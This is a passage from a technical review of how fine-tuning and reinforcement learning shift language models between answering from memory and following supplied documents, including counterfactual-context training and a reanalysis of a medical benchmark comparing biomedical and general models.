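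The researchers worked this out mathematically for a toy model with one layer and a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each word of the input gets. The input has three words: a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The right answer is always the context word. Up to a constant, each example pushes attention towards the context by

Push = a_c × a_s × (v_c − v_s) × (1 − p)

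Here a_c and a_s are the attention on the context word and the subject word, v_c and v_s are how strongly each word points to the right answer, and p is the probability that the model gives that answer. The subject's score, v_s, represents parametric knowledge. For example, if the model has learned Thailand's capital, the word "Thailand" already points to Bangkok. A positive push increases attention to the context, and a negative push reduces it.

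An example with invented figures shows how the balance can shift. Suppose the right answer gets a score of 3 from the context word, and a score from the subject of 8 if the model knows the fact or 0 if it doesn't. Each of the 19 wrong answers scores 0, and known and unknown facts are equally common. The pushes below leave out the factor a_c × a_s, which is the same for both kinds of example.

| Attention on the context | Fact | Probability of the right answer | Push |
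|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Unknown | 19% | +2.4 |
| 50% | Known | 93% | −0.4 |
| 90% | Unknown | 44% | +1.7 |
| 90% | Known | 64% | −1.8 |

When attention is split evenly between memory and the context, the unknown facts have much more influence on training than the known ones, so attention moves to the context. By the time 90% of attention is on the context, the model has become worse at the facts it knew, because it gives too little weight to the stronger signal from memory. At that point, the known facts have slightly more influence.

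This mechanism doesn't fully explain the long decline in real models. In the example above, small enough training steps would bring attention to the point where the pushes cancel and leave it there. In the published proof, the reversal happens on the second of two steps, with a suitably chosen learning rate (the size of each step), whereas the decline in real models lasted hundreds of steps. The paper also shows that training lets the toy model memorise the answers to examples that initially needed the context. Those examples gradually become redundant, which would keep moving the balance towards memory and may better explain the long decline.

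The explanation also assumes that memory gives a stronger signal than the context for known facts. If the context gave the stronger signal even for those facts, v_c − v_s would be positive and every example would push the model towards relying on the context. How often the assumption holds in real training data is an empirical question, and it matters a great deal for domain models.

Goyal and colleagues measured attention in a full-sized model, Llama2-7B, during training on Alpaca. Its average attention to the context rose and then fell, as the toy model would suggest. They make no causal claim from this, because information from the context spreads to other words in a deep network, and the model can also get it by attending to those words.

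### The part played by chat templates

Fine-tuning may also leave the ability to use context intact but make it harder to trigger. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) trace much of the loss to chat templates, the markers that developers put around a prompt to show which part comes from the user and where the model's reply begins. Pretraining data contains few such markers, so a model learns what they imply mostly during instruction tuning.

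One study compared the base versions of eight open models, from five families, with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. The researchers hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park in a long, irrelevant text and asked each model to retrieve it. Most models made more errors after instruction tuning. When the researchers removed the chat template from the prompt, the tuned models made far fewer errors, and some did better than their base versions.

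The effect varied in size. Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered 92.1% of the sentence's key words with the template and 95.8% without it, while the 7B version recovered 99.2% and 99.8%. Both models did better without the template, so they cannot have lost the underlying skill.

The template also shifted the models' attention away from the user's text and toward the start of the reply, at least in the attention head that the researchers examined. To test whether this shift caused the errors, they increased selected heads' attention to the user's text. Recall in the 13B model rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, less than half the gain from removing the template. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, the same change slightly lowered the score. The shift in attention therefore explains the errors only in part, at most.

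Like Goyal and colleagues, Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is training examples a model can answer without the user's text. They used attention to estimate what share of the instructions in three popular datasets depended on that text, and found 10%, 18% and 23%. These estimates are rough because they depend on the threshold the researchers chose. For the dataset with 23%, other thresholds gave results from 6% to 34%.

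Still, the two studies measure different things. The hidden sentence about the sandwich is not in any model's weights, so the model has no competing answer to recall, and failing to find the sentence does not show memory overriding a document. The test also compares models only before and after training, so it could not have detected context use rising and then falling in between.

The template alone cannot explain the fall in context use that Goyal and colleagues found, because they used the matching template at every point in training. The fall could instead come from a bias that grows during training and that the template triggers. Retesting the late copies without the template would help show whether the fall depends mostly on prompt format. It would if the copies followed the false biographies again, but not if they still named Leonardo da Vinci.

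### Which documents a model learns to follow

Fine-tuning can also change which documents a model follows without changing how often it follows them overall. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) studied four Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how well each feature of a context, such as its length, separated the contexts a model followed from those it didn't.

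During ordinary instruction tuning, all four models became more likely to follow contexts that were short and fluent and that shared words with the question. The researchers interpret these features as shortcuts that the models use instead of evaluating whether a context is relevant.

Later stages of training could undo the preferences or strengthen them. Many developers follow instruction tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. DPO largely removed the preferences in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but in an 8-billion-parameter one trained on different pairs, it strengthened the preference for contexts that resemble the question. The researchers attribute this to differences between the preferred and rejected responses in the two datasets, which is plausible but not established with so few models and datasets.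 The pattern was also less consistent when the models checked claims against real evidence.

The same experiments also complicate the finding that context use rises and then falls. The researchers tested the 1-billion-parameter Llama model during training on the conflict questions that Goyal and colleagues had published, and it gave the context's answer roughly 80% to 90% of the time throughout. They saved a copy of the model only every 1,000 steps during instruction tuning, so they could have missed an early peak, but they are unlikely to have missed a later fall to 35%.

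Several differences could account for this. The model was smaller and newer, and the training data was different. A small model may also hold weaker memories, which a document can override more easily. The prompt described the task as reading comprehension, but this is a less likely reason because Goyal and colleagues had tried similar wording without preventing the fall. Instruction tuning evidently does not always cause a large fall.

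If the preferences carry over to professional documents, a model used in medicine or law could favor a misleading web page that is short, fluent and full of the words in the user's question over a guideline, which is often long and technical. The same preferences could also distort corrupted-context tests, because false passages written by a language model tend to be fluent.

### When training makes a model depend on documents

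Fine-tuning can make models neglect the text they are given, but it can also make them rely on it more heavily. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Information Abundance Paradox* that when useful information is available in the context during training, there is less pressure on the model to store it in its weights. The model then does well with a good document and badly with a false one or none.

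Their fine-tuning experiment used questions about health, law, economics and psychology. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each field. In three conditions, each training question came with eight one-sentence documents. Either all eight came from the question's field, half did, or all came from a different field. Another group of models trained on the questions alone. They then tested the models on new questions with supporting documents, with misleading ones and with none.

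These are the results for the largest model, averaged over the four fields:

| Training | Accuracy with supporting documents | With no documents | With misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 85.4 | 63.5 | 36.9 |
| Questions only | 86.6 | 64.1 | 43.4 |
| Irrelevant documents | 86.3 | 64.7 | 43.0 |
| Half relevant documents | 89.8 | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Relevant documents | 89.8 | 58.4 | 28.5 |

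Training with relevant documents raised the model's score by 4.4 points over the original model when it was given good documents, but lowered it by 5.1 points when it was given none and by 8.4 when they were misleading. Training on questions alone made the model harder to mislead, although it answered hardly any more questions from memory. This suggests that the training changed the balance between memory and context rather than just adding knowledge. The result fits the toy model of Goyal and colleagues, in which training on questions about known facts without a context shifts attention away from the context.

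The results with relevant documents are harder to explain with the gradient account. The 14-billion-parameter model could already answer 63.5% of the questions unaided, so many of its training documents were presumably partly redundant, yet training with them increased its dependence on documents. This may be because the documents were unusually helpful. A language model had written them specifically to support the correct answer, and they raised even the untrained model's score from 63.5% to 85.4%. If a document gives a stronger signal than memory, the formula above predicts that training will push the model towards the document. Alternatively, context use may have peaked during training and then declined a little. The researchers tested only the finished models, so their results can't rule this out.

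They also looked at where training changed the models. A transformer has attention modules, which move information between words, and feed-forward modules, which many researchers associate with stored facts. Training with relevant documents shifted the gradients towards attention, compared with training on questions alone. The researchers then trained some models with relevant documents but updated only one kind of module. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 12 points lower with misleading documents and 2.2 points higher with supporting documents when they updated only attention than when they updated only the feed-forward modules. This is better evidence than the gradients alone because the researchers controlled which modules could change.

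The paper's title refers to a broader claim about the training context window, the amount of text a model can process at once during training. The researchers pretrained small models (up to 750 million parameters) on the same 10 billion tokens of books, but with different window sizes. Accuracy on closed-book questions peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. When an earlier chapter is still in the window, a model can use it to predict later text and relies less on having memorized it.

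They support this with a short mathematical argument. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that a model's weights must hold if the model sees k tokens and its error is to stay at or below ρ. For any longer window m,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

because a model with the longer window can always ignore the extra text and do what the other one does. So a longer context never requires more storage in the weights and may permit less. The argument doesn't show that training will find a solution that stores less.

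A mismatch in length between training and test inputs could explain at least part of the decline. The closed-book questions averaged only 65 tokens, so models trained on very long windows were tested on inputs quite unlike most of their training. In the researchers' language-modelling tests, the best window was 512 tokens for texts averaging 28 tokens and 8,192 for texts averaging 504. The mismatch could produce that pattern without any change in where the model stores its knowledge.

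Easy access to context can make models depend on it for some tasks but not others. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models on artificial tasks, varying the number of worked examples in the prompt. With more examples, models came to depend on them for operations on strings of letters or bits, but dependence stayed about the same for two arithmetic-like tasks on digits. The researchers attribute this difference to models relying on the context when that is easier than learning the rule.

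Older experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest the same. When they trained Fusion-in-Decoder with one passage per question, the passage contained the answer 48.5% of the time, and the memorisation ratio was 14.1%. With 20 passages, at least one contained the answer 83.1% of the time, and the ratio fell to 2.0%. The number of passages changed along with how often they contained the answer, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. But it makes sense that a model will learn to answer from memory if its training passages often lack the answer.

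### What this predicts for domain data

Under all of these explanations, including documents in the training data is not enough to teach a model to use them. The effect depends on whether the document helped the model produce the target response, given what the model already knew. The explanations differ on what training changes. Goyal and colleagues describe a shift in the balance between memory and context. Wang and colleagues describe a model that keeps its ability to use context, although the template suppresses it. Wangsajaya and colleagues find a change in which documents the model follows, and Uzunoglu and colleagues find that helpful documents can make the model too dependent on them. More than one of these changes could happen in the same training run.

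Except for the experiment on health, law, economics and psychology, these fine-tuning studies use general instruction data or trivia, so applying their findings to a medical or legal corpus is an inference. But the gradient account makes fairly specific predictions that developers could test.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general model on medical questions, each paired with a textbook page. Much of the pages' content, such as the fact that insulin lowers blood sugar, is already in the model's weights. The model's use of context should rise at first, as it learns from the pages that contain new information. Later, the familiar pages should have more influence and move it back towards answering from memory. Scores on closed-book medical exams could keep improving throughout, since those exams test recall. The reduced use of context would show only when a document contradicted what the model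 had learned, as a revised guideline might.

The prediction is different for documents the model could not have known, such as a patient's test results. The model cannot produce the right answer without them, so training on them should keep teaching it to use the context. The effect should be stronger for a guideline that reverses an earlier recommendation, because the answer the model remembers is wrong. But if the developer trains on the same records or guidelines many times, the model may memorise them, which would make them redundant too.

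Filling a training set with documents that the model needs would have drawbacks. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) found that fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on context-dependent tasks made it more faithful to its context but cut its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Other training methods, including the one in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, mix in examples with counterfactual context.

The order of training should matter as well. Whether a document is redundant depends on the model, so fine-tuning on the same medical questions and articles could teach one model to use the articles and another to answer from memory. More of the articles are likely to be redundant for a model that has already gone through continued pretraining on them than for its general counterpart. If the gradient account is right, the better the continued pretraining works, the less fine-tuning will teach the model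 to use documents. A developer can check for this before fine-tuning a model by measuring that model's perplexity on each target response without its document.

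## Training meant to change the balance

Ordinary fine-tuning has the side effect of changing how a model treats the documents it is given. Some training methods are designed to change this, so that the model uses good context and is not misled by bad context.

Training can make a model reject more false documents just by making it trust all documents less. To find out whether its judgement has improved, researchers need to test it with correct context that contradicts its memory as well as with false context. Some invented figures show why:

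| Imaginary model | Keeps a right answer despite a false document | Corrects a wrong answer from a true document |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 90% |
| After a general shift towards memory | 70% | 60% |
| After an improvement in judgement | 70% | 90% |

Both trained models do equally well when given false documents, so a test that used only false documents could not distinguish them. Of the studies below, only one, on reinforcement learning, ran this control in full. A study of gated fine-tuning ran part of it.

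### Counterfactual and irrelevant contexts

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, trained for two goals at once. They fine-tuned Google's T5 and PaLM models, with 3 to 540 billion parameters, to follow relevant context and ignore irrelevant context. The target answer depended on the context:

| Context in the training example | Target answer |
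|---|---|
| Relevant and true | The correct answer |
| Counterfactual | The false answer in the context |
| Irrelevant or missing | The model's own closed-book answer from before fine-tuning |

When the context was irrelevant, the model was trained to repeat its earlier answer, even if that answer was wrong. This was meant to teach it to fall back on memory without teaching it new facts.

The researchers tested whether the models followed context by giving them counterfactual passages for questions that all five original models could answer unaided. They tested whether the models ignored irrelevant text by giving them passages on the right topic that did not contain the answer. A model passed this second test if its answer did not come from the passage, even if the answer was wrong.

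Standard fine-tuning, the main comparison, trains a model to give the true answer whether or not the context supports it. After the new training, PaLM 540B did 24 times as well at following counterfactual passages as it did after standard fine-tuning, and 6 times as well at ignoring irrelevant ones.

A general shift towards context cannot explain both gains, because it would make a model worse at ignoring irrelevant passages, as happened when the researchers trained only on relevant contexts. The models that made both gains had evidently become better at judging whether a passage answers the question, but had not learned to judge whether it is true. When a passage placed Roger Waters in the Rolling Stones, the trained T5 model named the Rolling Stones as his band, and the researchers counted this as a success.

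Li and colleagues also found that training on contexts that lack the answer can teach a model to ignore documents. In versions of the training data with no counterfactual examples, a stricter filter cut the estimated share of contexts lacking the answer in one part of the data from 35% to 5%. PaLM 62B then followed counterfactual passages 33% of the time, up from 20%, and the larger T5 model did so 54% of the time, up from 51%.

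### Leaving out the right document

RAFT, the open-book training recipe, leaves the right document out of some training examples. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of examples that included the right document, and the best share ranged from 40% to 100% across three general question sets.

On questions about Hugging Face software, RAFT scored 74.0, against 42.6 for a model tuned on questions alone and then given documents. Some of that advantage may come from RAFT no longer being distracted by irrelevant text. On the software library Torch Hub, RAFT with documents scored 84.95, almost the same as the question-only model without them (84.94). HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, gives better evidence that RAFT uses what it is given: it scored 35.3, against 6.4 for the question-only model without documents. Part of that gain came from training on written-out reasoning,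 since RAFT scored 25.6 without it. The researchers used no false documents, so they could not tell whether RAFT had become better at judging documents or just more reliant on them.

Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *TriageRAG*, isolated the effect of the missing document. They adapted Qwen3-4B separately to medicine, science and computer science. The model wrote its own questions from a field's documents, then tried each one four times with retrieved passages and four times without. When the model could not reliably answer a question unaided and the search had missed the evidence, the researchers trained it to give the right answer despite the unhelpful passages. These questions made up about a fifth of the training examples, and most of the rest came with passages that contained the evidence.

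They compared this with SimRAG, an earlier method that discards every question whose source passage the search fails to find. The scores are average accuracies:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no passages | 52.3 | 87.4 | 68.0 |
| Untrained, with passages | 61.7 | 85.3 | 63.6 |
| SimRAG | 63.7 | 85.7 | 61.8 |
| TriageRAG | 64.8 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
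| TriageRAG with the missing passages put back | 63.7 | 84.3 | 61.9 |

Putting the missing passages back removed almost all of the advantage over SimRAG, so that advantage came from the examples without evidence. Sorting the questions carefully mattered much less. Random selection, which also keeps examples without evidence, came within 0.7 points of TriageRAG in every field, though with a larger model the gap in computer science was 2.3 points.

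In science and computer science, the gain could simply come from the model relying more on memory. Passages lowered the untrained model's score, and TriageRAG brought it back to about the closed-book level. A model that had learned to ignore its passages would score about the same.

The medical results are harder to explain that way. On PubMedQA, passages raised the untrained model's score from 31.0 to 68.2, so a model that ignored them would do badly. TriageRAG scored 81.6 there, only a point below SimRAG, so it was evidently still using the passages. It also beat SimRAG by more than three points on two sets of exam questions. It may have learned when passages help, or just that they help more with yes-or-no questions about research than with exam questions. Varshney and Yadav did not test false passages, which might have distinguished these two explanations.

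These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. Training on answers that the context does not support probably makes a model rely more on memory, which hurts when the test measures how well the model follows the context and helps when the search often fails. The share of such examples may also matter. Under random selection, 46% of the medical examples lacked the evidence, and the PubMedQA score fell to an average of 78.5 over three runs.

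### Training with and without context

Training only on helpful context comes much closer to producing a general shift. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, fine-tuned three models on 29,000 instruction examples, either with relevant passages or without any. They then tested both versions, with context provided, on 11 question sets. In one set, the passages were counterfactual and the passage's answer was scored as correct.

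| Base model | All 11 sets, trained without context | All 11 sets, trained with context | Counterfactual set, trained without context | Counterfactual set, trained with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

When tested without context, the models trained with context did worse. Uzunoglu and colleagues likewise found that training with relevant documents makes a model depend on them. Attention also shifted toward the context, which received the most attention for 23.6% of the words generated by the model trained without context and 60.6% of those generated by the model trained with it.

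The researchers also trained models on false facts. Models trained without a document in the prompt memorised more of the falsehoods and forgot more of what they had learned before. Including a document seems to protect existing memories because it makes storing the new answer less necessary.

This protection depends on what the model is trained to predict. In the experiments above, it was only the response. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to predict the passages as well, its score on the counterfactual set fell from 72.3 to 47.0. Continued pretraining also trains a model to predict its documents, so it may weaken the protection too.

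Training on an equal mix of examples with and without context produced the most balanced single model. Choosing between two models according to whether the prompt contained context scored slightly higher on average (56.7 against 55.6). But this rule depends only on whether a document is present, so it would send a question with a false document to the model more likely to rely on it. The researchers assumed throughout that the context was reliable and did not run a control with false documents.

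### Training on damaged text

Corruption fine-tuning prepares a model for documents that are damaged but not false. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a tiny model (4 million parameters) to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then fine-tuned it on sequences with some numbers blanked out or replaced.

Fine-tuning with half of the numbers corrupted gave the best trade-off. The original model's accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of a sequence was corrupt, while the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell that far only at 90% corruption. On clean sequences, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 0.997, compared with 0.999 for the original. Training with 70% corruption reduced clean accuracy to 0.922, and training with 90% reduced it to 0.600, with smaller gains in robustness.

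The tiny model learned to infer a pattern from the remaining numbers, which still determine the right answer. It holds no facts about the world, so no remembered fact competed with the context. Its results therefore don't justify using 50% for medical or legal documents.

Garg and Beck also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on corrupted text and found no single best rate of corruption. The gains were clearest on questions about a passage, and smaller on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. Some of these gains could come from a shift towards memory, since Llama may already know the answers. Garg and Beck left the answers in the passages intact and did not use false ones, so their results can't show whether this shift happened.

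### Rewarding answers from memory

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. If a model always repeats the answer in a false document, it never produces the right answer for training to reward. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) proposes a method called Knowledgeable-R1 to get around this. The model answers each question with and without the document. When an answer given without the document is good, training can reinforce it as a response to the prompt that includes the document.

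The size of the push depends on how an answer compares with the others:

Advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model gives four wrong answers when the prompt contains a false document. Each gets a reward of 0, so ordinary reinforcement learning has no better answer to reinforce. Now suppose the model gives four more answers without the document, and three are right and get a reward of 1 each. Over all eight answers, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.3. Training then makes those right answers more likely when the false document is present.

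The method also rewards right answers, whether they are given without a document or based on one. However, it reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, and in one experiment that penalty soon fell to 1% of its full size. This seems likely to shift the model towards answering from memory.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on equal numbers of correct and false contexts from ConFiQA, a set of questions with counterfactual passages. They then sorted the test questions by whether the original model could answer them unaided, which gave them the control:

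| Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Several conflicts: memory right, document false | 46.5 | 79.6 |
| Several conflicts: memory wrong, document correct | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Simple questions: memory right, document false | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Simple questions: memory wrong, document correct | 72.0 | 73.1 |

On the questions with several conflicts, the model scored 33 points higher with false documents and 3 points lower with correct ones. The larger gain doesn't prove that the model became better at distinguishing false documents from correct ones. The ordinary model may already have relied less on false documents than on correct ones, but still enough to follow them. In that case, slightly reducing its reliance on all documents would restore many right answers and lose few.

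Another experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers doubled the weight on answers based on the document, Knowledgeable-R1 beat ordinary reinforcement learning with both correct documents (78.0 against 77.4) and false ones (32.7 against 19.7). A shift toward either memory or the document should have made one of these scores worse.

The model still used the documents it was given. On a set of multi-step questions, it answered 43.9% correctly with false documents and 36.7% with no documents, probably because the false documents also contained true facts that helped with other steps.

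Some of the improvement came from better recall or reasoning. Without documents, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 31.5% on the same multi-step questions, about five points below Knowledgeable-R1. On the questions with several conflicts, Knowledgeable-R1 also did better when both the document and the original model's memory were wrong (22.6% against 10.4%).

The share of false documents in training also matters. Knowledgeable-R1 beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the false-document test by 17 points when 50% of the training documents were false, by 9 points when 25% were, and by 3 points when 1% were. The model may have learned a rule for when to distrust a document, and the researchers take the remaining 3-point lead as evidence that it did, but the shrinking lead suggests that much of the effect comes from the model learning how often documents are false.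 A developer whose retrieved documents are nearly always correct would probably get a much smaller benefit from training on them.

*Parameters vs. Context* (2026) has the same goal but gets its candidate answers differently. Its method, TRACE, takes right and wrong answers from debates between several AI agents, then trains the model to favour the right ones.

### Adding a gate

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, left the weights of Llama 2 7B unchanged and trained an add-on with about 37,000 parameters. It adjusts the model's internal state at an early layer:

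New state = old state + gate × correction

The add-on computes the gate, a number between 0 and 1, from the old state. The gate sets how much of the correction the add-on applies, from none at 0 to all of it at 1.

The researchers used only 200 training questions. Without context, the model had answered half of them correctly in all three attempts and had failed the other half every time. For the questions it knew, they trained the gate to open when the passage was false or unhelpful and to stay closed when the passage agreed with the model's answer. For the questions it did not know, they supplied a correct passage and trained the gate to stay closed. When a passage contradicted a fact the model knew, the target reply included a note about the conflict and both answers, much as Wang, Feng and colleagues had proposed.

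Accuracy on known questions rose from 34.6% to 60.9% with short false passages and from 25.3% to 61.2% with long ones. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights on the same examples barely helped. The model's target reply contained both the true and the false answer, so these scores don't show that it chose the true one over the false one.

Zeng and colleagues ran part of the control, testing the model with correct passages on questions it could not answer without them. Accuracy stayed between 97% and 98%, which rules out an indiscriminate shift towards memory. The gate seems to have prevented such a shift. Without it, the correction worked about as well against short false passages, but accuracy with correct passages fell to about 89%.

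Still, the gate may detect conflicts with the model's firm memories rather than false passages. Every false passage in the test contradicted something the model reliably knew. The model may have held equally firm but wrong beliefs about some of the questions it failed, but the researchers did not report those questions separately. If the gate responds to any conflict, it would also flag a correct passage that contradicts such a belief, though the user would at least see both answers.

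### Beyond the training data

Most of these tests use data similar to the training data. Zhang and colleagues designed RAFT for models that are trained and used on the same document collection. Varshney and Yadav trained a separate model for each field, so their results do not show whether training a model on medical documents would help it handle scientific ones.

The gated model's gains carried over to new sets of general-knowledge questions. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 62.5% on a set with false statements, and it also rose slightly with correct statements. With near misses, the gain was 10 points, compared with 24 on the original data.

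*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* includes results on two sets of multi-step questions that the models had not trained on. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new method raised Qwen's scores by 3.6 and 0.3 points, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 4.2 points on one set and lost 1.9 on the other. The training questions were also multi-step questions about general knowledge, so the new questions were fairly similar to them.

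Training a model to rely on supplied text can also change how it uses images. Lee and colleagues built image-reading models on top of their language models, and those whose language models had trained with text passages mentioned fewer objects that were not in the picture. For Llama 2, a standard measure of such errors fell from 9.3 to 7.3. This suggests that the training makes models rely more on whatever the prompt supplies, which is useful when the picture is reliable.

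This training may be harder to carry over to professional documents. Many of the false passages in these studies contradict well-known facts, so a model can learn to reject claims that contradict what it has firmly memorized. A revised guideline also contradicts a model's memory if the model learned the old version, so training on false trivia could make a medical model worse at accepting real revisions. Researchers could test this with the urology association's decision to drop sacituzumab govitecan. They could give a model the real announcement and a fabricated one that withdraws a treatment still in use, then see whether training helps it reject only the fabrication.

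## Domain models compared with general models

Most people who use a medical or financial model download it already trained and want to know whether it handles documents better than its general counterpart. Testing the two side by side answers this question, but it cannot show which part of the training made the difference, because developers usually change several things at once.

The most direct comparison is *HealthContradict*, the source of the coffee example. Zhang and colleagues took their questions from TREC, a series of search-system competitions run by a US government standards agency. Experts had already established the right answer to each question and marked which web pages supported it. The 81 questions include whether copper bracelets relieve arthritis, whether ginger helps with nausea and whether mobile phones cause cancer. For each question, the researchers paired pages that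 supported yes with pages that supported no, using each page only once, which gave them 920 pairs in total. The pages average 2,347 words, and the longest has more than 30,000.

The researchers tested each model in five conditions: with no page, with the correct page, with the false page, and with both pages in either order. They compared three biomedical models with their general counterparts. These are the accuracies for the two larger pairs, with GPT-4o for reference:

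| Model | No page | Correct page | False page | Both, correct first | Both, false first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B (medical) | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o (general) | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

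When given correct pages, both medical models beat their general counterparts, by 21.1 points in the Llama pair and 10.9 in the Qwen pair. When given false pages, Meditron3-8B was 23.0 points ahead of Llama, but the medical Qwen model was 13.2 points behind the general one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that biomedical models are strong partly because they use correct context while resisting incorrect context, but in these two pairs only Meditron3-8B did both better than its general counterpart.

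Extra medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the gains with correct pages. Meditron3-8B beat Llama by less than three points on each of three standard sets of medical questions, and the medical Qwen model scored lower than the general one on all three.

The gap between a model's scores with correct and false pages roughly measures its sensitivity to context, because a model that ignored the pages would score the same with both. The gap is 22.0 points for the general Qwen model and 46.1 for the medical one, which looks like a general shift towards context. In the Llama pair the gap hardly differs (32.2 points for Llama and 30.3 for Meditron3-8B), but Meditron3-8B scored over 20 points higher with both kinds of page. That looks like better judgement, though it could also be a greater readiness to answer no.

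### The model that always answers no

The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "no" would get that score in all five conditions and look robust. It would beat every model in the study, including GPT-4o, when those models are given false pages. It would beat Llama even when Llama is given correct pages.

Meditron3-8B clearly doesn't always answer no, since its accuracy depended heavily on which page it was given. But even a slight tendency to answer no would raise its accuracy with false pages, because most of those pages support yes.

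Zhang and colleagues also report macro F1, which scores a model's yes answers and no answers separately and then averages the two. Each score falls when the model misses cases where that answer is right or gives that answer where it is wrong. The always-no model would get 84.7 for no and 0 for yes, or 42.4 overall. Meditron3-8B got 54.2 with false pages and 88.0 with correct ones, so it cannot have answered no every time. Macro F1 reduces the benefit of leaning towards no but does not remove it. Llama got 37.3 with false pages, so the always-no model would beat it on this measure too.

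Accuracy and macro F1 together usually reveal which way a model leans. Let e be the share of wrong answers, M the macro F1 as a fraction, and y the share of pairs whose right answer is yes (0.265). Then

Share answered yes = 1 − √(1 − e / (1 − M)) − y

For Meditron3-8B with false pages, e is 0.392 and M is 0.542, so the model answered yes about 36% of the time. That share and the error rate give the numbers of correct yes and no answers. The equation has a second solution, with a plus sign before the root, but it usually requires more correct yes answers than there are yes questions. Both solutions are possible only for Llama with false pages.

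This gives the following percentages of right answers, which may be off by a point or two because the published scores are rounded:

| Model | Right answer | No page | Correct page | False page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 100 | 100 | 54 or 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 70 | 59 | 32 or 20 |
| Meditron3-8B | Yes | 65 | 76 | 43 |
| Meditron3-8B | No | 89 | 97 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 60 | 75 | 58 |
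| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 92 | 77 | 53 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 67 | 87 | 47 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | No | 90 | 88 | 39 |

Llama leans towards answering yes, and Meditron3-8B leans towards answering no. With no page, Llama gets almost every yes question right but misses 30% of the no questions, while Meditron3-8B misses about a third of the yes questions. With false pages, Meditron3-8B is much better than Llama at rejecting a false yes but worse at rejecting a false no. A shift towards answering no would produce this pattern.

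If yes and no questions count equally, Meditron3-8B gets 55% right with false pages and Llama gets either 43% or 54%. Meditron3-8B's 23-point advantage therefore shrinks to about 12 points or about 1, and the published scores don't show which. With no page, Llama does better than Meditron3-8B by the same measure (85% against 77%).

Leaning towards no can be sensible in a health model, because many of the remedies that people ask about online don't work. But doubting remedies in general is different from recognising a false page, and it would produce wrong answers on a set of questions where most of the treatments work.

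The result for the Qwen pair is more secure. On both yes and no questions, the medical model did better than the general one with correct pages and worse with false pages, which a bias towards one answer could not produce. A model does not need medical adaptation to do well with false pages. GPT-4o, a general model, got about 66% of the yes questions and 64% of the no questions right with them.

### Why correct pages lowered the general models' scores

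Llama's accuracy fell 7.9 points and Qwen's fell 6.6 when they were given correct pages, even though these pages supported the right answer. Both losses came from questions whose correct answer was no, where Llama fell from 70% to 59% and Qwen from 92% to 77%. When the question was whether mobile phones can cause cancer, the correct page lowered Llama's probability for no from 0.72 to 0.57 but raised Meditron3-8B's from 0.74 to 0.96.

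The prompt may partly explain this result. It puts the question first and the web page last, and the researchers compared the probabilities of YES and NO as the next word after the page rather than letting the models write out an answer. The question may be thousands of words back by then, and the most likely continuation of a web page is more text from the page. When no page is given, the answer comes right after the question.

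Both Llama and Meditron3-8B did best with short contexts, but Meditron3-8B held up better than Llama with long ones. Some of its advantage with correct pages may therefore come from handling long prompts or this unusual format better, rather than from weighing evidence well.

The format can go badly wrong, as the smallest pair shows. The general Llama 3.2 1B scored 28.6% with correct pages and 26.0% with false ones, close to the 26.5% that a model would score by always answering yes. Its biomedical counterpart scored 9.2 points higher than it did with false pages, but this is no evidence that the biomedical model resists false text, because the general model answered yes to nearly everything.

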